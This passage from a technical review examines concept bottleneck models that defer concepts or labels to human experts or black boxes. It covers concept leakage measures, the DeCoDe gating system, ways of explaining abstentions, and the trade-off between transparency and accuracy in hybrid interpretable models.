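Experts also differ in their strengths. Suppose one dermatologist is right on 95% of faint veils and 70% of streaks, and another has the opposite strengths. Training on their pooled answers gives a = 0.825 for both signs. A model with p = 0.85 would predict both signs itself, although sending veils to the first dermatologist and streaks to the second would be more accurate. Pugnana and colleagues point to methods that learn to choose among several experts. These methods need enough answers from each expert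 to distinguish skill from luck.

Even a single expert's accuracy can change, as a trainee gains experience or a specialist tires at the end of a shift. The post-hoc methods described earlier, which estimate the expert's accuracy separately from the classifier, could update that estimate without retraining the whole system, but the data are hard to get. Once the system is in use, the clinic sees the expert's answers only on deferred cases, so it would have to send the expert a random sample of the other cases to learn whether the expert has improved on those. It would also need the right answers, which for melanoma may mean waiting for a biopsy.

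Limited capacity is a separate problem, because λ penalizes each deferral but doesn't cap the number of deferrals. If a dermatologist can review 40 lesions a day and the model defers 60, the clinic could rank them by a − p, the expert's expected advantage, and send the top 40. This amounts to raising λ on busy days. Ranking works only if the clinic can wait for all the day's cases and the estimates of a and p are accurate enough. When lesions arrive one at a time, the clinic has to set a threshold in advance and keep some capacity in reserve.

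The expert's answers may be the hardest requirement to meet. CUB has 112 concepts and 11,788 photographs, so a full set would contain about 1.3 million answers. One approach that needs fewer answers is to collect them on a sample and train a separate network to predict when the expert will be right. Rare, difficult cases then have the fewest examples, unless the sample deliberately includes more of them.

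## How much interpretability survives when some decisions are deferred?

Researchers call concept bottleneck models interpretable in several senses, and deferral does not affect them all in the same way. The table separates four senses. A "concept account" is the list of concept values from which the model computed a label.

| Meaning | Measure | If the model defers a concept | If the model defers the label |
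|---|---|---|---|
| The model computes the label from concepts alone | Share of labels with a concept account | Unchanged | Lost for that case |
| Concept values mean what their names say | Concept accuracy and leakage scores | Depends on the person for that value | Values unchanged, but they no longer decide the label |
| Correcting a concept changes the label sensibly | Accuracy after corrections | Kept, since the person's answer acts as a correction | Lost for that case |
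| People understand the model better | How well people predict the model's output | Unknown | Unknown |

For a strict bottleneck, the first measure is task coverage. Models that pass on more than the concept values need a stricter test. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the bird dataset CUB in which concept embedding models were about as accurate with a tenth of the concepts as with all of them, so the models cannot have relied mainly on the named concepts.

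Parisini and colleagues test whether corrections work by setting every concept to its true value and comparing the model's accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true values. Two of their bottlenecks, trained on synthetic images of 3D shapes, differed only in how heavily training weighted the concepts. Both predicted nearly every concept and label correctly. When given the true concept values, one stayed at 100% accuracy and the other fell to about 33%. The second model's label predictor had learned to rely on the decimals in its predicted concept probabilities, which are lost when concepts are set to their true values of 0 or 1.

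Measuring how well people understand a model usually takes a user study. In a forward simulation test, people see an explanation and try to predict the model's output. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) ran this test on two text classifiers. With the paper's own concept explanations, participants predicted the output correctly 98% of the time on beer reviews and 87% on news articles, compared with 83% and 78% with an older method's explanations. *ConSim* (2025) replaces the people with language models, which is cheaper but leaves open whether people would do as well. In one of its examples, a method scored higher on several technical measures of its concepts, but those concepts were less useful for predicting the model's output.

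Agreement with the model is a poor substitute for this test, because someone who copies every label agrees perfectly and may understand nothing about the model. Furby and colleagues treated agreement as a sign of trust and found that the trust was sometimes misplaced. Ratings of usefulness may not reflect understanding either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants in six hospitals, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. A study of seven radiologists, too few to settle much, reported better understanding and more accurate scoring of prostate scans.

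### What a person's answer does to a concept account

When a dermatologist supplies the value for a veil, the label predictor applies the same weights as before, and anyone can still follow the calculation. But the explanation now mixes human and machine values, which is common even when the model defers only a little. With seven signs and a concept coverage of 90%, only about 48% of lesions would have all seven values from the machine if the deferrals were independent (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

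The system should therefore record whether the model or a human supplied each concept value. When a dermatologist marks a veil as present, that is evidence about the lesion but not about whether the model can recognise a veil. An auditor who pooled human and model values would credit the model with the dermatologist's correct answers.

A person can also infer a concept's value from the label, as when a birdwatcher who recognises the species fills in the colour of a hidden leg. Changing how the model is trained cannot prevent this. An interface could reduce it by offering "not visible" as an answer, but the label predictor would have to be able to handle that answer.

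### An audit of a thousand cases

In the CIFAR-10H experiment, where 16 concepts cannot separate cats from deer, Pugnana and colleagues report a task coverage of 0.816 and a system accuracy of 0.984 at λ = 0. At these rates, 816 of every 1,000 labels would come with an explanation in terms of concepts, 184 would not, and 16 of the 1,000 would be wrong.

The published averages do not show whether the model or people made the 16 mistakes. People probably described every image and then labelled the cats and deer, in which case all 16 mistakes were theirs. An auditor could then read all 816 accounts without finding a wrong label, because every mistake would be among the 184 cases with no account. People would also have supplied all 13,056 concept values in those accounts.

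This supports the serious objection that deferring labels removes explanations where they matter most. Easy cases rarely need an explanation. A patient or regulator is more likely to want one for a hard case, where the system may only be able to name the person who made the decision.

On CIFAR-10H, however, the missing concept accounts would have been of little use. A bottleneck would have to guess between cats and deer, so it would mislabel about 92 of the 184 images, and the concept accounts for those mistakes would look as sound as any others. Deferral reduces the 92 mistakes to 16, none of which has a concept account. An auditor should prefer this, because a missing account is at least easy to notice.

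That defence works only when the concepts are incomplete and the deferred cases are those where the concepts are not enough to determine the label. On the synthetic data, lowering the deferral cost λ from 0.15 to 0.05 reduced the number of wrong labels per thousand from about 50 to 2, but it also reduced the number of labels with a concept account from 833 to 301. Even if label deferral produced all of that improvement, it corrected at most 48 labels while removing 532 concept accounts. In roughly nine out of ten of those 532 cases, the model would have given the right label with a concept account, though this estimate is approximate because each λ has its own model.

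### Can the expert's reasons fill the gap?

Deferring a label to a person loses interpretability that a bottleneck provides, even though the concept values stay visible and the person can give reasons.

The visible concepts narrow the expert's choice but don't explain it. For a deferred cat, they rule out eight of the ten classes and leave "cat" and "deer". The expert then looks at the image and picks one for reasons the concepts don't capture. To test this on other data, one could fit a simple rule that predicts the expert's labels from the concept values of deferred cases. If the rule does no better than always choosing the expert's most common label, the visible concepts do not account for the expert's decisions.

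Asking for reasons is more promising. In their user studies, Furby and colleagues asked participants to mark whether the model's suggestion, its concepts, or neither had influenced each decision. This takes one click and shows whether the concepts mattered, but not which ones. A fuller record would name the deciding feature. If experts gave "antlers" as their reason on dozens of deferred images, a developer could add antlers to the concepts, and the model could then label many of those images itself.

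People's stated reasons need checking too, because people may come up with them after deciding. A second expert could read the stated reason and the concept values, without seeing the image, and try to predict the first person's label. This is forward simulation applied to a person. Nobody can run this check on Pugnana and colleagues' experiments, because their data contain people's labels but no reasons. If the decision were deferred to an opaque model instead of a person, there might be no reasons to collect.

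It is also unclear how much the concept values would help the expert who receives a deferred case. Bogani and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models improved people's accuracy only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people interacted with the model. Deferred cases are often difficult, which favours showing the concepts, but when a lesion is hard to diagnose because it is blurred, its concepts are usually hard to identify too.

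### How leakage gets into a concept

Leakage undermines interpretability even in the cases that the model doesn't defer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's sex and stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The name helps to predict "male" but has nothing to do with age.

A model's predictions of a concept can be perfectly accurate and still leak information. Suppose a model scores 100 lesions for a veil as follows.

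| Lesions | Number | True value | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with a veil | 30 | Present | 0.97 |
| Harmless mole with a veil | 10 | Present | 0.83 |
| Melanoma without a veil | 20 | Absent | 0.17 |
| Harmless mole without a veil | 40 | Absent | 0.03 |

All 100 scores are correct when rounded at 0.5. But their exact values also reveal the diagnosis, so a flexible label predictor can reach 100% accuracy from this one concept. Using only the presence or absence of a veil, it can reach only 70%, by labeling every lesion with a veil a melanoma and every other lesion benign.

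If the model defers the veil for one of the ten moles that have one, and a dermatologist correctly answers "present", the value changes from 0.83 to 1. That is closest to the score for a melanoma, so the prediction changes from a correct "benign" to a wrong "melanoma". If dermatologists answered correctly for all 100 lesions, accuracy would fall from 100% to 70%. In a model that leaks, deferring a concept removes information that the label predictor was trained to use.

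Joint training, which minimises the label loss plus α times the concept loss, can favour this leak. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of exactly 0 and 1 would bring the average concept loss to zero, while the scores in the table raise it to 0.077. But they also cut the label loss from 0.607, the best possible from the veil alone, to nearly zero. The leak therefore lowers the total unless α is above about 8. Even at a higher α, the model can leak with a smaller concept loss by moving the scores closer together while keeping them distinct. This may be why Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as α rose but never reached zero. When α was above roughly 10, training often failed to learn the label well.

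Leakage, where a model encodes extra information in its concept values, is more likely when the concepts are incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy findings such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which a local biopsy cannot show, so the model may encode information about spread in its value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrected the grade would unknowingly erase that information. When the researchers removed concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Deferring the label is a more transparent way to handle missing concepts than encoding the missing information in other concepts' values.

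The consistency theorem for the deferring model requires independent training, which keeps the label loss from influencing the concept predictor. Parisini and colleagues consider an independently trained model free of leakage by construction if it passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor. Its concepts may still depend on the wrong part of the image. Galliamov and colleagues cite earlier work that traced which pixels influenced each concept and found that, under all three ways of training, concepts often did not depend on meaningful features of the input.

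### How researchers score it

Parisini and colleagues score leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a true concept c, its predicted value ĉ and the label y, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any concept. In the example, half the lesions are melanomas, so H(y) is one bit. The true veil value provides 0.12 bits about the diagnosis and the model's score provides the whole bit, so the CTL is 0.88. A companion score, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts and shows whether the value for "veil" also reveals the value for "streaks".

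Setting every concept to its true value would not reveal the leak in this example. The model's accuracy would drop to 70%, but a label predictor trained on the true veil value would also reach only 70%, so comparing the two would show no shortfall. Parisini and colleagues warn that good accuracy after corrections doesn't rule out leakage in an ordinary bottleneck, although poor accuracy is a sure sign of it. In concept embedding models, even poor accuracy is an unreliable sign, because models with more leakage can respond better to corrections.

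The most common of the other scores, the oracle impurity score, compares how well small networks predict each concept from another concept's learned value and from its true value. Parisini and colleagues found it well above zero in models that could not leak. On CUB, its correlation with the accuracy lost under correction was 0.44, against 0.72 for the CTL. On a skin-lesion dataset, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.49. This comparison favours scores that detect the same leaks as the correction test, which is itself imperfect. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* fits one simple classifier to the true concept values and another to the predicted ones, and counts any advantage of the second as leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also use information theory. They found that the stability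 of their measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it, and they validated it mainly on synthetic data.

All of these scores except the last explicitly treat the dataset's concept labels as the truth; the last uses the specified concepts in general as its reference point. CUB's concept values are set per species, so a model that recognises the species and looks up its leg colour would match the labels exactly. Its CTL would be zero, even for photographs that do not show the legs.

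### Does less leakage cost accuracy?

In the veil example, removing the leak lowers accuracy by 30 points. Skirzyński and colleagues measured a real case with their pictures of robots. A bottleneck trained on concept labels from an image–text model was 71.9% accurate on its own and 53.6% accurate after they corrected every concept. They traced the drop to leakage.

Galliamov and colleagues report the opposite for their penalty on extra information in the concepts. The table gives their CUB results for one version of the penalty, with leakage measured by the oracle impurity score.

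| Model | Leakage without penalty | Leakage with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, rounded values | 4.31 | 2.59 | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| Independent, rounded values | 3.77 | 3.58 | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| Joint, probabilities | 4.69 | 2.01 | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 4.30 | 2.43 | 71.8% | 74.1% |
| Intervention-aware concept embedding model | 8.74 | 6.15 | 75.9% | 77.8% |
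| Autoregressive bottleneck | 3.90 | 2.84 | 76.1% | 77.7% |

Every model became more accurate and scored lower for leakage. But the independent model gained the most accuracy, 4.5 points, while its leakage score barely changed. Something other than reduced leakage must explain that gain. The penalty may help the networks to generalise.

The leakage figures are also difficult to interpret. Parisini and colleagues' argument implies that the independent model with rounded values cannot leak, yet it scores 3.77. Several penalised models score lower, though they can't leak less than a model that doesn't leak at all. The score counts any departure from the true relations between concepts, including concepts that reveal too little about one another, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to leakage.

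On AwA2, the animal dataset, the same penalty raised accuracy slightly in some models and lowered it by up to 1.3 points in others. The penalty also could not make up for missing concepts. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of CUB's concepts, the leakage score of the joint model with probabilities rose from 4.69 to 16.29, and the penalty reduced it only to 13.26.

Their results on corrections are also mixed. They describe accuracy as rising steadily when they correct more concepts in the penalised models. But for the joint model with probabilities, they give an average accuracy of 65.6% over the whole series of corrections, which is below the 72.7% it reached with none. If accuracy had only risen, the average could not be lower than the starting value. The average was still better than the 54.4% for the version without the penalty, so the penalty probably makes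 corrections safer. How much accuracy is lost or gained is still uncertain.

### What the deferral experiments measured

Pugnana and colleagues' main experiments report label accuracy, concept accuracy, task coverage and concept coverage. They include no leakage score and no test of whether people understand the model. The paper infers interpretability from the architecture and from independent training, and states that concept bottleneck models "guarantee" the interpretability that a deferring black box lacks. (It also uses examples to show how concepts might explain the deferral itself, which is a separate question.)

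The inference is sound for one of the four meanings. When the model does not defer, it computes the label from concept values, so task coverage gives the share of labels that can be explained in terms of concepts. It is less certain that these values represent the concepts they are named after. The encoder for CUB learned to recognise species, so it may infer "black legs" from the species rather than from the legs themselves.

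Their accuracy figures provide some unintended evidence that corrections work. At λ = 0, perfect experts in effect corrected every concept for the concept-only version on the synthetic data, and probably on CIFAR-10H too. On both datasets, this version was about eight points more accurate than it was without deferral. If it had relied heavily on leakage, it would probably have become less accurate, as the robot classifier did. It could still have a smaller leak, because the gain from better concepts would hide the effect.

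Leakage scores would have been easy to add, because the CTL needs only the predicted concept values, the true ones and the labels, which were all available in the experiments. The CTL should be computed with deferral switched off, because deferring most of the cats and deer changes the mix of labels and therefore H(y). Measuring understanding would take new studies, in which people see explanations that mark which values came from a human and which from the machine, and then predict what the model would do, including when it would defer.

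## Can the model explain why it deferred, and does that cost accuracy?

An explanation such as "melanoma, because of an atypical network and a veil" gives the reasons for a diagnosis but not for a deferral, which depends on how the model's chance of being right compares with the dermatologist's. Suppose a model with λ = 0.10 defers a pale lesion and a dark one. On the pale lesion, the model has a 55% chance of being right and the dermatologist has an 80% chance, so the main reason for deferring is that the signs fit both diagnoses. On the dark lesion, the chances are 85% and 99%, so the main reason is that dermatologists almost never get this pattern wrong.

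In the deferring concept bottleneck model, "defer" is one of the label predictor's outputs, so it depends only on the concept values. Pugnana and colleagues use a three-layer network as the label predictor, and people can't read its weights the way they can read a list of points. But a clinic that uses seven yes-or-no signs could run the network on all 128 combinations in advance and list the ones it defers. With 112 bird concepts, there are too many combinations to list, so a person can only change a few values at a time and check whether the model still defers.

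In principle, the outputs also give the model's and the expert's chances of being right. With the softmax loss and λ = 0, the ideal share for each label is proportional to its probability, and the ideal share for "defer" is proportional, by the same factor, to the expert's chance of being right. Shares of 0.30 for "melanoma", 0.25 for "benign" and 0.45 for "defer" would imply a chance of 0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.55 for the model and 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82 for the dermatologist. A trained network may not give sensible estimates, since a "defer" share above one half would imply a chance above 1 for the dermatologist.

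Deferrals on concepts are harder to explain, because each concept predictor works from the image. When the veil predictor defers, a person learns which value is in question, but not whether the cause is blur, an unusual colour or the dermatologist's skill at identifying veils.

### The sparrow in the grass

Pugnana and colleagues write in their published abstract that their models "can explain the reasons for deferring on the final task". Their main example is a CUB photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, for which a model trained with λ = 0.1 deferred five of the 112 concepts. They point out that several of these are hard to judge from the photograph because grass partly covers the bird's underparts, the bill is not clearly cone-shaped, and the back is barely visible.

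A simulated annotator then supplied the five values, and the model chose the right species. Without them, it would have got some of the five wrong and chosen the wrong species. The true values of all 112 concepts would have made it even more confident, but a person would have had to provide every one.

The model seems to have chosen its questions better than chance. If five of its values were wrong, roughly its average on CUB, five random questions would cover two or more of them only about 1.5% of the time. But we can't tell from this example how often the model chooses well, because the researchers selected the photograph as an illustration, and a difficult photograph probably has more wrong values than average.

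The example also doesn't show what the abstract claims, because it explains how five answers changed a label, and the model never deferred the species. The model does defer the label in two of the four further examples in the appendix. In both, the annotator still gave wrong values for parts that the photograph doesn't show, an upper tail in one and a belly in the other. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that the model was right to defer, since correcting concepts would not have been enough to identify the species.

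That is a reasonable account of why deferring helped, but not of why the model deferred. The label predictor could not detect that the tail and belly values were wrong, so it must have deferred because the whole pattern of values resembled patterns that were ambiguous in training. To check whether the wrong tail value caused the deferral, a researcher could replace it with the true value, leave the other 111 unchanged, and see whether the model still defers.

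The explanation for the sparrow's five concepts is also a guess that people made from the photograph. The rule implies that the model estimated the annotator's accuracy to be over ten percentage points higher than its own. Hidden parts make concepts harder for annotators too, so poor visibility alone does not produce such a gap. CUB's annotators recorded which parts they could not see, so a researcher could compare deferral rates for visible and hidden parts across the whole test set. A more direct test would be to paste grass over a clearly visible bill and see whether the model starts to defer on the bill's shape.

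### A gate that reads concepts

In DeCoDe, the system by Chengbo He and colleagues, a separate component called a gate chooses who decides. The gate receives the predicted concept values and assigns a probability to each of three modes: the model alone, the person alone, or both together. The system uses the most probable mode. A final network then produces the label from the model's prediction, the person's label, or both, with zeros in place of whatever is missing.

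No dataset records which mode is best for a photograph, so He and colleagues use a rule to set the gate's training targets. The target is "model alone" if the model is right, "person alone" if only the person is right, and "both together" if both are wrong. They also describe a softer version that spreads the target over several modes. A second part of the loss rewards correct final labels, and a penalty discourages the two modes that use a person.

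The rule affects how to interpret the gate's choices. Under the basic rule, the gate mostly chooses "both together" for concept patterns on which the model and the person both tend to fail, so the choice is not a sign that they have complementary strengths. Combining two wrong answers can still sometimes help, if the final network has learned which pairs of mistakes go with which label.

To show how the gate decides, He and colleagues average the concept values of the cases in each mode. They report that the model keeps cases with distinctive concepts, while the modes with a person rely more on visually striking attributes that suit people. The averages don't establish this, because if the gate sent most gulls to people, "white" would score highly in that mode even if the gate had based its choice on the bill. And if the simulated people made errors at random, as the paper's description suggests,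 they had no special skill with striking attributes, so any pattern in the averages would reflect where the model is weak.

DeCoDe can also revise its concept values to match the correct label after someone supplies it. This may make the record more consistent, but the revised values don't explain why the model deferred. For example, if a birdwatcher names the species and the system then changes "brown wings" to "black wings", the new value played no part in the decision to defer. An audit log would need to keep the original values.

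### Tests with unreliable experts

He et al. tested DeCoDe on image datasets of birds, skin lesions and faces. These datasets contain no human decisions, so they simulated an expert by adding errors to 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The last column of the table below gives accuracy without a person.

| Dataset | Concepts | Classes | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 112 | 200 | 96.9% | 80.9% |
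| Derm7pt (skin) | 8 | 2 | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| CelebA (faces) | 6 | 256 | 90.7% | 35.3% |

The evaluation compares DeCoDe with three existing deferral methods on the same underlying concept model. It plots accuracy against the share of cases in which a person took part, so the methods are compared at equal human effort, assuming each case takes the same time to review.

| Dataset | 10% expert errors | 30% and 50% expert errors |
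|---|---|---|
| CUB | Slightly behind the rival L2D-REAL when people take part in few cases, stronger when they take part in more | Gains grow as people take part in more cases |
| Derm7pt | Competitive with the best methods | Gains grow as people take part in more cases |
| CelebA | The only method that keeps improving as people take part in more cases | The same |

A version of DeCoDe without the "both together" mode did reasonably well when it rarely consulted people, but its accuracy fell sharply when the expert's labels were poor. Most of DeCoDe's robustness therefore seems to come from combining the model's and the expert's answers rather than from choosing better whom to ask.

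Random errors make combining answers unusually easy, though. Suppose the model is right on 80.9% of birds, the person is right on 70%, and each wrong answer is an independent random pick from the other 199 species. When both name the same species, they are wrong in only about one in 2,000 such cases. Real birdwatchers and image networks both confuse similar sparrows, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence. DeCoDe's advantage could shrink considerably with real experts.

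The skin result at 50% errors is also puzzling. With only two classes, an expert whose label is flipped half the time is no better than a coin toss, and no system can gain from such answers. If "50% errors" means instead that a random label replaces half of the expert's labels, some replacements will be right by luck and the expert will be right 75% of the time. A gain is then possible, but the expert is much better than the error rate suggests. (For birds the two definitions are almost equivalent, since a random species is nearly always wrong.)

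### What the gate leaves out

A person who understands the gate still doesn't fully understand DeCoDe's labels. The network computes a second set of features from the image, which have no names, and the model's label scores are the sum of two parts,

f(c) + f̃(z),

where c contains the concept values and z the unnamed features. The concept part f is a single linear layer, so its weights are readable. The other part is not. During training, a penalty keeps the prediction from concepts alone close to the full prediction, which limits the influence of z without removing it.

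On CelebA, this influence is probably substantial. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so labels based on them alone could be right for at most 64 of the 256 classes. If the classes were equally common, accuracy could not exceed 25%, yet the model reached 35.3%. Unequal class sizes and extra information in the exact concept scores could each explain some of the excess.

The gate does not receive z, so it decides whether to defer without some of the information behind the prediction. Two lesions may have identical concept values while the unnamed features push one prediction towards "benign" and the other towards "melanoma". The gate must make the same decision for both, even if the model is usually right about one kind of lesion and wrong about the other.

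### Reasons that a person can read

A gate that takes concepts as input can still be a network too complex to follow. A decision tree is easier to read, because each case follows one path of yes-or-no tests. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example with two kingfishers. Both have black upperparts, a breast that is not black, and a black bill that is not "all-purpose" in shape. The tree then tests for a grey back. The bird without a grey back is correctly labelled "Green Kingfisher". The other goes through two more tests, which find that its forehead is not grey and its bill is dagger-shaped, and ends at a leaf marked "defer".

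Anyone can check this path against the photograph, which they can't do with the sparrow's five deferred concepts. But one test on the path is redundant, since a dagger-shaped bill can't also be an all-purpose one. The path also doesn't show why that leaf defers. For that, the tree would need to include how the training birds that reached the leaf were divided among species, and how often the tree and its replacement were right about them.

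*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) addresses the problem of superfluous tests for linear models that abstain when their score falls between two thresholds. It looks for the smallest set of input values that guarantees the outcome, whatever the other values are. The earlier skin lesion score gives two points each for an atypical network, a veil and vascular structures, and one for each of the other four signs. Suppose the model now answers "benign" up to two points, abstains at three or four, and answers "melanoma" from five.

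If a lesion has all three two-point signs, those three values guarantee the label "melanoma". A lesion with only a veil and streaks scores three points, so the model abstains. An explanation that guarantees abstention must include both of those signs, or the score could fall to two or lower. It must also include the absence of four of the other five signs, including both two-point ones, or the score could reach five. The explanation therefore needs six of the seven signs. Abstention can take longer to explain than a label because the explanation has to rule out both "benign" and "melanoma".

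A counterfactual explanation is shorter. It gives a small change to the input that would have led the model to answer, such as "without streaks, the model would have answered 'benign'". In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) proposed counterfactuals for classifiers that compare each case with stored typical examples. They wrote that nobody had explained abstentions before. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extended the idea to any classifier by fitting a simple model to the abstention rule around a single case. In its tests, counterfactuals were simple but identified fewer of the relevant features. The skin example shows why, since the counterfactual names one sign, although six are needed to guarantee the abstention. The paper does not establish whether either kind of explanation is useful to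 people.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that explains only some of its abstentions. It abstains when a prediction is too uncertain or appears unfair. When it abstains because of unfairness, it gives the reviewer a readable rule and a comparison with similar people. It gives no such reasons when it abstains because of uncertainty, which is the case that most resembles deferral in a concept bottleneck model.

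*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) lets a model reject a case because the explanation of its prediction is poor. The paper argues that earlier methods for deferring and abstaining ignore explanations when choosing which cases to hand over. A concept bottleneck model could do the same by deferring a diagnosis when its concept values look unreliable, even if the label seems certain.

### What a readable rule costs

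He et al. made the most direct comparison by training one version of DeCoDe with a gate that reads concepts and another with a gate that reads the image. They tested both on CUB with a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time. When the system rarely used the expert, the image gate was slightly more accurate. As the expert took part in more cases, the concept gate became more accurate and stable than the image gate.

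The image gate may have its small lead because the image contains clues that no concept describes, such as blur or an unusual pose. These clues could help it find the cases where the model is most likely to fail, which a gate must do to use a few questions well. The concept gate may do better later because 112 meaningful inputs are easier to learn from than a whole photograph when training data is limited. It has no extra information, since the system computes the concepts from the same image.

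The low end of the curve matters most for a model that is supposed to defer only when needed, and the readable gate reduces accuracy somewhat there. The drop appears small, but one dataset and one level of expert accuracy are not enough to establish its size. It could well be larger for skin lesions, where eight concepts leave out more of the image than 112 do.

Rule-based classifiers provide encouraging but less direct evidence. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, built a classifier whose abstentions come from the same readable rules as its labels. On 30 tabular datasets, its average accuracy was 2.6% higher than the next-best rule learner's. So a rule-based classifier can abstain for readable reasons without being less accurate than its peers. But the comparison was with other rule learners, so it doesn't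 show how much accuracy an unreadable abstention rule would have added.

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) offers another way to judge whether a deferral was worthwhile. Its method sends each case through a series of small trees, each of which either gives a label or passes the case on. The series can be rewritten as a list with one rule for each leaf that gives a label, and the system defers a case if no rule applies. For a single tree, the method can also prove that the tree is optimal, which means that replacing any deferral with a label would worsen the training objective. A clinic could then see which tests led to a deferral and know that, on the training data, deferring was better than giving a label there.

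## What changes when the model defers to a black box?

A dermatologist who takes over a diagnosis can give reasons for it, but nobody can read how a large image network reached its label, so each deferral to such a network leaves one fewer case that people can inspect. In research on hybrid interpretable models, which pair a readable model with an opaque one, a system's transparency is the share of cases that the readable model decides. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) already used this definition, under which a black box has a transparency of 0 and a fully interpretable model has a transparency of 1. For a strict concept bottleneck with an opaque fallback, transparency equals task coverage.

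A network is in some ways an easier expert to work with than a person. It can label the whole training set, which gives the deferral rule plenty of answers to learn from, and there is no daily limit on how many cases it can handle. With a network as the expert, the deferral cost λ represents the loss of an explanation instead of human effort. At λ = 0.05, the ideal rule gives up at most 20 concept-based explanations for each extra correct label.

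### A bottleneck with a direct route to the label

Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, designed a concept bottleneck model to work even when many training images lack concept labels. Its concept predictor has extra outputs that predict the label directly. If the highest concept probability is above 0.75, the system passes the concept values to the label predictor as usual. Otherwise, it uses the direct prediction and shows no concepts. Lockhart and colleagues trained the two stages independently and rounded the concept values to prevent leakage.

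The researchers built three yes-or-no tasks from image datasets with ten classes each. In one, the concepts are the CIFAR-10 classes, such as "frog" and "truck", and the label is whether the thing in the image is alive. The concepts determine the label completely, so a plain bottleneck can fail only by getting concepts wrong. The table shows the results on this task after the researchers removed concept labels at random from the training data.

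| Concept labels removed | Accuracy, plain bottleneck | Accuracy, with fallback | Labels with a concept account, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 65.3% |
| 25% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.3% | 95.6% | 11.0% |
| 75% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the plain bottleneck does worse than always answering "alive", which would be right 60% of the time. The version with a fallback loses hardly any accuracy, but at that point it is effectively a black box. An ordinary network trained on the labels alone reached 95.4% accuracy. When three quarters of the concept labels were missing, the system also explained at most 0.2% of its labels on the other two tasks.

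Even with every concept label available, the fallback left 347 of every thousand images without a concept-based explanation, while the system labeled only 18 more per thousand correctly than the plain bottleneck. That is about 19 lost explanations for each extra correct label, compared with about seven on a task about odd and even digits.

The fixed threshold may have caused some of the lost explanations. If training treated a removed concept label as "absent", then when three quarters of the labels were missing, a calibrated predictor would have learned to give even an obvious frog only a 25% chance of being a frog. A threshold of 0.75 would then reject almost every image. Lockhart and colleagues tested only that threshold, so their results do not show how accuracy changes with transparency.

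Their switch would also need changing for most concept sets, because it uses only the highest probability, which makes sense when exactly one concept is present. With the seven skin signs, one obvious sign would make the system accept all seven predictions even if the other six were guesses, while a mole that clearly has no signs would go to the fallback. The switch also doesn't account for whether the direct prediction is more reliable, so the system abstains on concepts without learning when to defer.

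### When an explanation costs nothing

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start from the idea that a black box may be the most accurate model overall and still be "overkill" for many cases. If a simple rule does equally well on those cases, it can replace the black box there. The saving is easy to express. Let κ be transparency, s the readable model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and b the black box's accuracy on those same cases. Both systems give the same answers on the remaining cases, so

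system accuracy − black-box accuracy = κ(s − b).

Using the readable model doesn't reduce overall accuracy if it is as accurate as the black box on the cases it keeps. It can be less accurate than the black box on the cases it defers. Its accuracy on the cases it keeps can also be low, as long as the black box would do no better. When the label is close to random, for example, both models will do poorly, so using the readable one doesn't lower accuracy.

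Wang and Lin's method needs only the black box's predictions, not its inner workings. One version uses a few if-then rules and sends a case to the black box when no rule applies. Another computes a weighted sum of the inputs and calls the black box when the sum falls between two thresholds. Training balances accuracy, simplicity and transparency. Changing the weights on these aims produces a curve of models from the black box to the fully readable model.

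How far transparency could rise without reducing accuracy depended on the dataset. In survey data on juvenile delinquency, two rules covered 80% of cases, and the hybrid reached 90.6% accuracy against 90.4% for the black box, a difference of about two test cases. In census data, accuracy stayed nearly flat up to a transparency of about 50%. Accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose in data on police searches and on who accepts a shop coupon. In the coupon data, the best black box reached 77.4% and the best readable model 67.8%.

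These methods gave users poor control over transparency. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) reports that in census data a small change in the penalty for using the black box could move transparency from 0 to about 50%, and that repeated runs with the same settings gave different values. The "companions" introduced by Pan and colleagues in 2020 are more flexible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes them as rule lists that approximate a black box on part of the data. The black box can take over after any rule, so one list offers several levels of transparency. Even so, when Ferry and colleagues wanted at least 50% transparency on data about reoffending, they had to accept about 75% in half of the runs.

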